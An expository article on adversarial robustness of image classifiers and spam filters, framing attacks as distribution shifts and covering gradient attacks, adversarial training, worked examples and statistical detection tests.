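# Adversarial robustness as a generalisation problem

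## Generalisation, distribution shift and adversarial attacks

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. The problem is older than deep learning. By 2004, spammers were getting past simple spam filters by padding their messages with innocent words. Since 2013, much of the research has concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Even a classifier that labels nearly every new photograph correctly mislabels the same photographs after changes too faint for a person to notice.

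This is puzzling because machine learning has a well-developed theory of generalisation, which is how models perform on inputs they have not met in training. One line of research treats an attack as a change in the input distribution, so that a robust model is one that generalises across the change.

### Learning from a sample

Supervised learning starts with a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. Call $P$ the clean distribution: the training data and the ordinary test data both come from it. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss:

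$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability that $f$ mislabels a new input. Nobody can compute this probability, because $P$ is unknown. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the standard alternative, empirical risk minimisation, which picks the $f$ with the smallest average loss on a training set of $n$ labelled examples.

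$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Neural networks usually minimise a smooth stand-in for the 0-or-1 loss, the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability.

A model with low training loss can still perform poorly on new data. A program that stores every training image with its label makes no training errors but has no basis for labelling any other image. The generalisation gap, the difference between the risk and the empirical risk, measures this kind of failure.

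What keeps the gap under control is an assumption, namely that training and test examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, works through the standard bounds. Take a classifier that someone fixed before looking at the $N$ test examples. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin whose bias is the true error rate, and Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result on averages of independent quantities, limits how far the measured error can stray from the true one:

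$$\Pr\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f) - \mathrm{err}_P(f)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

With 10,000 test images, a classifier's test accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the distribution the images were drawn from, at 95% confidence. This holds regardless of the classifier's size or how it works internally.

Training error needs more care, because the learner chose $f$ by looking at the very examples that now grade it. If the choice was among a finite set $H$ of classifiers, one can add up the chances of a misleading sample over all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every member of $H$ then has a gap of at most

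$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|) + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a million candidates and 50,000 training images, the bound is 1.3 percentage points, again at 95% confidence. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, and Zhao notes that bounds based on counting parameters are often vacuous for modern networks. A held-out test set avoids this problem, which is a large part of why people trust it.

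The guarantee concerns only the average error over $P$. Suppose a classifier fails on every input in a region that carries one hundred-thousandth of $P$'s probability. A test set of 10,000 examples will most likely contain none from that region, and the failures there add only 0.001 percentage points to the true error. An attacker who can steer inputs into the region can nevertheless make the classifier fail every time, and this doesn't contradict the bound, which doesn't cover inputs chosen that way.

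### When the distribution changes

Zhao calls the same-distribution assumption a contract, and deployment often breaks it. A medical model moves to another hospital, or a vision system gets a new camera. If the new data come from a distribution $Q$, the risk there is

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where the last term is the price of the change. A larger sample from $P$ pins down the first term and leaves the second one open.

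A distribution over input-label pairs combines how often each input occurs, $P(x)$, with how likely each label is for that input, $P(y \mid x)$. Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$. For example, a spam filter that moves to a new user receives different emails, but whether a given message is spam stays the same. Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, as when the same symptoms point to different diseases in two populations. Label shift changes how common each class is, but not what each class looks like. Blond hair, for instance, is more common in Norway than in Italy but looks the same in both. Identifying the type of shift helps with diagnosis, but any guarantee depends on checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable.

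Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Suppose $Q$ gives positive probability to a region where $P$ gives none, and two possible worlds have opposite labels in that region but agree everywhere else. Training data from the two worlds look alike, so the learner returns the same classifier in both, and it must do badly on the region in at least one of them.

The difficulty of the task also depends on what the learner has access to in advance. When several data distributions share a task, researchers call each one a domain, and they distinguish the following settings.

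| Setting | Available during training | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generalisation | Labelled examples from one distribution | The same distribution |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled examples from one or more domains, plus some data, often unlabelled, from the test domain | That test domain |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from several domains, nothing from the test domain | A domain absent from training |

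The last two both aim at out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning good performance on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Domain generalisation has proved difficult. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, and found that plain empirical risk minimisation over the pooled training domains, carefully implemented, reached state-of-the-art results. They also found that many earlier papers did not explain how their settings were chosen. Without data from the test domain, there is no obvious validation set for choosing settings, so some of those papers may have tuned on the test domain, which would mean they were not doing domain generalisation.

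### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first account of adversarial examples in deep networks. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, with changes that were hard to see. Random changes do far less harm. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole pixel range made the digits barely readable, but about half of them still got the right label. When the changes were found by search, none of the digits got the right label, even though the changes were only about 6% as large as the noise.

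Later work mostly fixes the size of the change and asks whether any change of that size succeeds. For an input $x$ that $f$ correctly labels $y$, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ with

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Together with the norm, the rule for measuring size, it fixes what the attacker may change. A threat model states this and also what the attacker knows. In the white-box case the attacker has the whole network, parameters included. A black-box attacker can only send queries, or must prepare the attack on a substitute network and hope that it carries over. Often it does, up to a point. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set; changes computed for one network and scaled up to a size of 0.1 caused 43% errors on a network from the other half, against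 under 3% for random noise of that size. (Attackers who corrupt the training data pose a different problem, known as poisoning.)

The two most common norms for measuring a change to an image are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models, uses the standard budgets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Digital images typically store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels.

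The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving all of them by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to move one value halfway across its range, which the ℓ∞ budget does not.

Either budget only roughly captures "changes that leave the picture looking the same". For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed both budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the ℓ∞ version and leaves fuller notions of similarity to future research. The definition also assigns the original label to every permitted $x'$, which is reasonable only when the budget is small.

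Given a threat model, there are two error rates to report. Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which some allowed change causes a misclassification, so it can never be lower than clean error.

### How an attacker searches

A white-box attacker can use the same tool that trains the network, the gradient, but take it with respect to the input and climb the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

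$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The formula comes from treating the loss near $x$ as linear, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L$. An ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value change independently by up to $\varepsilon$, so this approximation is largest when every value changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The total increase is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With thousands of entries, tiny changes to each pixel value add up to a large increase in the loss.

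A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST with 1.6% error. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the error rose to 99%. A change this large would be extreme for a photograph, but MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits.

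Deep networks curve, and one long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. At each step, the attack recomputes the gradient at the current point $x^t$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, the projection simply clips each pixel value. The attack often starts from a random point in the set. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

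PGD proved less reliable for testing defences than hoped. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every gradient entry was rounded to zero, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the network's raw output scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made the attack work again.

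Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when the model's logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test. Attacks can miss harmful changes that exist, so they give only a lower bound on robust error.

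### Adversarial training

The main defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary risk minimisation with this worst-case loss in place of the usual one. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum at every training step, and the network learns from the attacked images with their original labels. If the true maximum were small for an input, no allowed change could raise the loss much, but a small value found by PGD does not guarantee this because the search can miss the worst change.

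Adversarial training makes networks more robust but tends to lower their accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The most robust ℓ∞ model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. On average, the ℓ∞ models for that dataset are 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

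### High accuracy and no robustness

Without such training, a standard WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network common in this research, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). For every test image that the network classifies correctly, there is another that differs by at most eight steps out of 255 in each colour value and that it misclassifies.

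By Hoeffding's inequality, accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images is very likely to be within one or two percentage points of a network's true accuracy on the clean distribution. A network that scores well on such a test therefore generalises well on that distribution. Szegedy and colleagues asked how such a network could be confused by adversarial examples, which look just like regular images. They suggested that these examples are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but they said they did not know how often such inputs occur. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the trained classifier to a Potemkin village because it works well on naturally occurring data but fails on low-probability inputs.

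Both suggestions place the failure where $P$ assigns little probability, which would make it a failure on some other distribution. But whereas pictures from a new camera come from a fixed source, the attacker computes images from the classifier, so a different classifier would face different images. Is zero robust accuracy then a failure to generalise, and if so, to which distribution?

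## The distribution that an attack produces

For a fixed classifier and threat model, the clean distribution determines the distribution of inputs that a worst-case attacker produces. In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) proved that a classifier's robust risk on the clean distribution equals its ordinary risk on this attacked distribution. Zero robust accuracy is therefore a failure to generalise to a distribution that one can write down. However, that distribution changes whenever the classifier does.

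### The attack as a map

Take a classifier $h$, and let $N(x)$ be the set of inputs that the threat model lets the attacker substitute for $x$, for example all images within 8/255 of it in ℓ∞. For a labelled example $(x, y)$, the most harmful substitute is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(h(x'), y)$$

The attack replaces the input and keeps the label, so it is a map on labelled examples:

$$T_h(x, y) = (x^*, y)$$

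Now draw examples from the clean distribution $P$ and apply $T_h$ to each. The results follow a new distribution, the pushforward of $P$ under $T_h$:

$$P'_h = T_h \# P$$

The attack-induced distribution $P'_h$ is the pushforward of $P$ under the attack. It gives any set of examples the probability that an example drawn from $P$ lands in that set after the attack. If a photograph of a cat has probability 1% under $P$, and the attack turns no other example into the same altered picture, then the altered photograph has probability 1% under $P'_h$ and keeps the label "cat".

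The proof that robust risk on $P$ is ordinary risk on $P'_h$ takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(h(x'), y)\Big] &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x^*), y)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P'_h}\,[\ell(h(x), y)] = R_{P'_h}(h)
\end{aligned}$$

The left-hand side is the robust risk, the worst-case loss that adversarial training is designed to minimise. It equals the expression to its right because $x^*$ is defined as the point where the loss reaches its maximum. The second line follows because $P'_h$ is the distribution of attacked draws from $P$. With the 0-or-1 loss, the robust risk is the robust error, so a network's clean and robust accuracies are its ordinary accuracies on $P$ and $P'_h$.

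The argument assumes that a worst substitute exists and that one can choose it regularly enough for $P'_h$ to be a proper probability distribution. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* that both assumptions hold for bounded inputs and an ℓ∞ budget when the loss and the model's real-valued output are continuous. The 0-or-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so their result does not cover it directly.

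The 0-or-1 loss also allows ties for the worst image. If one allowed change makes $h$ mislabel an image, many others usually do too, and if none does, all the allowed images tie, including the original. Several distributions therefore qualify as $P'_h$. They all give $h$ the same risk but can look quite different, so anyone describing what attacked inputs look like has to name the loss or the algorithm that produced them.

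Measuring robust error takes no more test images than measuring clean error. If the choice of $h$ doesn't depend on the test images, the attacked images are independent draws from $P'_h$, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it does to clean ones. Learning is harder because each candidate classifier has its own $P'_h$, so there is no single distribution on which to compare them. Tu and colleagues note that standard learning theory does not directly apply here, and they bound the worst risk over a Wasserstein ball, a set of distributions close to $P$.

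### What a real attack finds

$T_h$ is an ideal. As Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out, a definition of this kind only concerns whether a harmful input exists, and finding it may be computationally infeasible. A real attack such as ten-step PGD is a different map, $Q_h$, which also sends each example to a permitted one and has its own pushforward. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, call this the induced distribution. On no example can $Q_h$ do more damage than the worst case, so

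$$R_{Q_h \# P}(h) \le R_{T_h \# P}(h)$$

Tian and Mao write the two sides as equal, so they implicitly assume that PGD solves the maximisation. This is often nearly true for adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about 1% higher than under AutoAttack.

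The gap can be far larger when a defence spoils the gradients that the attack follows. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this failure, known as gradient masking, as one reason why measured robustness depends so heavily on the attack's settings. In the CIFAR-10 defence that gave PGD almost no gradient, most pixel values would have stayed where they started. PGD then induced little more than the clean distribution, perhaps with some random noise from the starting point, so high accuracy on it was no evidence about $T_h$.

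Unlike an attack, a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to a given input alters the classifier's answer. Many verifiers analyse a simpler, conservative approximation of the network, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that these can fail to certify inputs that are robust. It reports that networks trained with PGD often do well under exact verifiers, while common approximate verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. True robust accuracy therefore lies between the share of inputs that a verifier certifies and the share on which an attack fails.

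### When the change alters the true label

$T_h$ does not change the label $y$, which makes sense only if no permitted change alters what the image shows. Diochnos and colleagues group definitions of an adversarial example by what the classifier's answer on $x'$ is compared with. Here $c(x)$ is the true label of $x$.

| Definition | The attacker succeeds when |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | $h(x') \ne h(x)$ |
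| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \ne c(x)$ |
| Error region | $h(x') \ne c(x')$ |

All three definitions agree if $h$ labels $x$ correctly and the change preserves the true label. The pushforward above follows the corrupted-instance definition. If an attacker turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 within the budget, a perfect classifier outputs "5", which is an error under this definition because the image keeps the label 3. The two-line proof still holds, but $P'_h$ now contains mislabelled examples, so risk on it no longer measures mistakes.

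Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition, under which a perfect classifier always has zero risk. But this definition requires true labels for the altered inputs. Those labels are usually unavailable, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition, as do most experiments.

The assumption fails more often at larger budgets. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change the true label of MNIST digits within common budgets. Their program took a digit, looked for the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it. They ran it on 100 test digits and also altered digits by hand, then asked people what they saw. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, people gave a new label to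 21% of the program's images and 26% of the hand-made ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

They then tried these images on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could move its answer away from the original label. The network agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The guarantee was correct, but some of the changes it covered turn one digit into another.

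Attacks can also change what an image shows at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), which is far smaller than 0.4. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 of these, or about 7% of the whole attacked test set, no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. Excluding them raised the network's accuracy to 79.49%. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

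An estimate from three labellers on the same team is rough, but the problem probably matters most for networks that are already fairly robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which altered images fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robustly trained. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with changes that people barely notice, so bad labels cannot explain an accuracy of zero.

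### How it differs from a natural shift

$P'_h$ has some unusual properties compared with a natural shift, which is a change of distribution that no attacker chose, such as one caused by a new camera.

- It depends on the classifier, which appears twice in $R_{P'_h}(h)$, as the thing under test and as the source of the test. If someone swaps in another classifier $g$ and keeps $P'_h$, the result is $g$'s error on an attack prepared for $h$, which may be much lower than its error on an attack of its own.
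- It uses the label. The map takes $(x, y)$ as its input, and the direction in which it moves $x$ depends on $y$. An attacked image can therefore contain information about its label that the clean image lacked.
- It moves no example further than $\varepsilon$, and every attacked image has a clean partner close by. A natural shift has no such limit, and there need not be any matching of old images to new ones.
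- It is chosen to raise the loss, so $R_{P'_h}(h)$ is never below $R_P(h)$. A new camera might by luck produce easier pictures.

*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) similarly distinguishes two theoretical models of attack. In one, the attacker picks the change after seeing both the fitted model and the test example. In the other, the attacker knows the true data distribution and shifts the distribution of the inputs without changing the probabilities of the outputs given an input.

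### A worked example

A small example, adapted from a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), allows exact calculation. The model combines one strongly informative feature with many weak ones.

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has 401 features. The first has mean $2y$, the other 400 each have mean $0.1y$, and all have independent normal noise with variance 1. The sign of the first feature predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy. The sign of any one of the other features is only 54% accurate, but the sign of their sum is also 97.7% accurate, because the noise partly cancels.

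Both classes are normal clouds of the same round shape, so the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean and takes the sign of the score

$$s(x) = 2x_1 + 0.1\,(x_2 + \dots + x_{401})$$

The score multiplied by $y$ has mean $2^2 + 400 \times 0.1^2 = 8$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. Clean accuracy is therefore $\Phi(8/2.83) = 99.8\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

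Now let an attacker change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The score is linear, so the worst change pushes each feature by the full 0.2 against its weight. All the weights are positive, so the map is simply

$$T_h(x, y) = (x - 0.2\,y\,\mathbf{1},\; y)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The attack-induced distribution has the same noise as before and new means, $1.8y$ for the strong feature and $-0.1y$ for each weak one. The mean of $y\,s(x)$ falls from 8 to $2 \times 1.8 - 400 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.4$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-0.4/2.83) = 44.4\%$, worse than a coin toss.

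The weak features account for 8 of the 8.4 points that the score loses. Tsipras and colleagues point out that when the budget is twice the weak features' mean, as it is here, those features look as if they came from the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes more generally how a feature can be useful on clean data even though an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label.

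Suppose the classifier's owner now treats this as an ordinary distribution shift, collects plenty of labelled attacked examples, and trains a new classifier on them. The best weights are again the means, which are now 1.8 for the strong feature and −0.1 for each weak one. On fresh data from this fixed distribution, the score has mean $1.8^2 + 400 \times 0.1^2 = 7.24$ and standard deviation 2.69, which gives 99.6% accuracy.

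On clean data, the weights on the weak features now have the wrong sign. The mean score is $1.8 \times 2 - 400 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.4$, and accuracy is 44%. If the attacker targets the new classifier, starting again from clean inputs, it pushes the weak features the other way, to a mean of $0.3y$. The mean score then drops to $3.24 - 12 = -8.76$.

| Classifier | Clean data | Attack on the original classifier | Attack on the classifier itself |
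|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Retrained once | 44% | 99.6% | 0.06% |

If a new sensor had caused the same change in the means, retraining would have been the right remedy and the 99.6% would have lasted. Here it lasts only until the attacker adapts to the new classifier. The retrained classifier generalises very well to the distribution it learned from, but that distribution was produced by an attack on the old classifier.

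The 99.6% is largely due to the attacker's use of the label. The attack moves each weak feature by $-0.2y$, so the attacked features still predict $y$, but with the sign reversed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a related effect in neural networks, which it calls label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM images were more accurate on FGSM test images than on clean ones. Its explanation is that a one-step attack using the true label makes a simple, predictable change that the network can learn to recognise, and it advises against testing robustness with such attacks.

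Hiding the label from the attacker may not prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found it even when the attack did not receive true labels. The small example suggests one way this could happen. An attacker who used the original classifier's prediction in place of $y$ would make the same change 99.8% of the time, so the attacked data would be almost identical.

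The attack changes the probability of a label given an input, which is called concept shift when the shift is natural. High values of the weak features indicate +1 in the clean data and −1 in the attacked data, so no single set of weights can be best for both. With photographs, by contrast, if a clear picture of a cat still shows a cat after every permitted change, one labelling rule is correct before and after the attack, and a classifier that follows it makes no errors on either distribution. In the example, the two classes overlap, so an input has no definite true label for the attack to preserve.

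The same issue arises at every step of adversarial training in neural networks. *Ignition Phase* (2025) gives each training round its own distribution, and its risk bound grows with the distance between successive distributions. Tian and Mao froze such distributions and retrained networks on them from scratch.

### The spam-filter game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied an attacker who adapts to the classifier. They observed that existing methods for data that changes over time did not let the change depend on the classifier. They modelled spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, with costs and payoffs for each.

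The classifier starts as naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word for and against spam. The adversary may alter spam messages but not legitimate ones. In the simplest version, it can only add words. It loses 1 point for each word it adds and gains 20 for every spam message that gets through. It looks for the smallest set of added words that makes the filter accept a message, and sends the message unaltered if that would take more than 20 words or if the filter already accepts it. Spam is still spam after words are added, so the true label is never in doubt.

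If $A$ is Adversary's map from original to altered messages, the distribution of spam after the attack is

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The attack changes only one of the two classes, spam, and the resulting distribution is a pushforward of the original spam distribution. The adversary-aware classifier of Dalvi and colleagues uses this pushforward in Bayes' rule in place of the original.

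They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest of the three penalties they tried for blocking legitimate mail, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 under the same attack. When Adversary could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

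The adversary-aware filter also did slightly better on legitimate mail, blocking no legitimate messages in the word-adding game, while naive Bayes blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer would rarely send a message unaltered, so a message without added words is more likely to be legitimate. As with label leaking, a classifier can learn from the changes that the attack makes.

However, the 93 missed messages correspond to the 99.6% in the small example. Adversary had designed its messages to fool naive Bayes and did not know that it faced a different filter. Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds to see what happens when both sides keep adapting. In each round, Adversary fitted a naive Bayes model to the outputs of the latest filter and attacked that model, then Classifier adapted to the attack. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every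 round, but the two players never reached an equilibrium. In the word-adding game, Classifier's payoff alternated between two values.

The cause was a cycle in the words Adversary used to pad its spam. It chose the words that looked most innocent. The next filter learned from that spam and stopped treating those words as innocent, so Adversary switched to others. Once the earlier words had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, and Adversary went back to them.

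The small example enters the same kind of cycle if retraining continues. The fresh attack on the retrained classifier gave the weak features a mean of $0.3y$. A third classifier trained on that distribution uses weights of 1.8 and 0.3, and scores 99.4% on clean data and 8.1% when attacked. The attack on it moves the weak means back to $-0.1y$, which is the distribution the first attack produced. The next classifier is therefore the same as the second, and robust accuracy alternates between 0.06% and 8.1%.

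## Whether attacked inputs lie outside the training distribution

A standard network classifies about 95% of images from the clean distribution correctly but misclassifies every image drawn from its attack-induced distribution, so the two distributions must differ. It is harder to tell whether the attacked images themselves lie outside the training distribution. Researchers disagree, partly because "out of distribution" has at least three meanings.

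### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

The weakest meaning concerns whole distributions. Two distributions $P$ and $Q$ differ if some event is more probable under one than under the other, and the total variation distance is the largest such gap:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same inputs. It describes a source of images, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular image is out of distribution.

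The support of $P$ gives a way to decide whether a single image lies outside the distribution. The support is roughly the set of all inputs that $P$ could produce. An input lies outside it if $P$ gives zero probability to some small region around that input.

Other researchers think of the training distribution geometrically. Most settings of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values look like static, and natural images seem to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, often called the data manifold. Moving along this surface changes things like pose or lighting, while moving off it produces images that no camera would take.

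A set of inputs can be out of distribution in one of these senses and not in another.

| Inputs | Different distribution | Outside the support | Off the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images that the classifier mislabels | Yes | No | No |
| Photographs of giraffes, for a classifier trained on cats and dogs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fresh test photographs with the usual sensor noise | No | No | Slightly |
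| Handwritten digits with a faint grey border, if every clean digit has a blank one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a classifier's clean error is 5%, each test image it mislabels is an ordinary draw from $P$. However, the distribution of these mislabelled images is at a total variation distance of 0.95 from $P$, because they all belong to an event that has a probability of 5% under $P$.

The same reasoning applies to any attack. Risk with the 0-or-1 loss is itself the probability of an event, so a change of distribution cannot raise it by more than the total variation distance:

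$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

An attack that raises a network's error from 5% to 100% therefore always produces labelled examples whose distribution is at least 0.95 from the clean one in total variation distance. If every image has one true label and the attack preserves it, the bound also holds for the images alone. In the weakest sense, every successful attack therefore takes the classifier out of distribution. But a defender can't use this difference to detect attacks without checking whether the classifier is wrong, and a defender who could do that would not need the classifier.

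### How far the attack moves the worked example

In the worked example, the attack moves each of the 401 features by 0.2. In any one feature this hardly shows: the total variation distance between clean and attacked values, for one class, is 8%. Over all the features together, the shift has Euclidean length $0.2 \times \sqrt{401} \approx 4.0$. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, so the class mean moves by four standard deviations, and

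$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi(4.0/2) - 1 \approx 95\%$$

Every attacked input is still within the support of the training distribution, because the Gaussian noise gives every region some probability. The data also fill all 401 dimensions, so there is no lower-dimensional surface that an attack could move an input off.

Even a shift this large is easy to miss. One obvious test flags inputs with a low probability density under the clean distribution of their class. When its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean inputs, it flags only about 14% of attacked ones, because the density depends on an input's squared distance from the class mean. That squared distance is about 401 for clean inputs, give or take 28, and the attack adds only 16. A test that measures how far each input lies along the direction of the attack flags 99% of attacked inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

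Low density is also a poor explanation of the errors. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.2. These random changes lower the density exactly as much as the attack does, but the classifier's accuracy stays at 99.7%.

### Statistical tests on sets of inputs

Two-sample tests, which estimate whether two sets of inputs came from the same distribution, support the view that attacked inputs lie outside the training distribution. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that attacked inputs must follow a different distribution from the one the classifier learned, since otherwise it would label them correctly. They then measured how many inputs a test needs to detect the difference.

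Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If $x$ and $x'$ are clean inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are suspect ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[k(x, x') + k(y, y') - 2k(x, y)]$$

The MMD is large when inputs resemble others from their own set more than they resemble inputs from the other set. To set a threshold, the test mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random many times and computes the MMD for each split. If the MMD of the original sets exceeds 95% of these values, the test rejects the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. The test should therefore give a false alarm on clean data about 5% of the time, as it did in these experiments.

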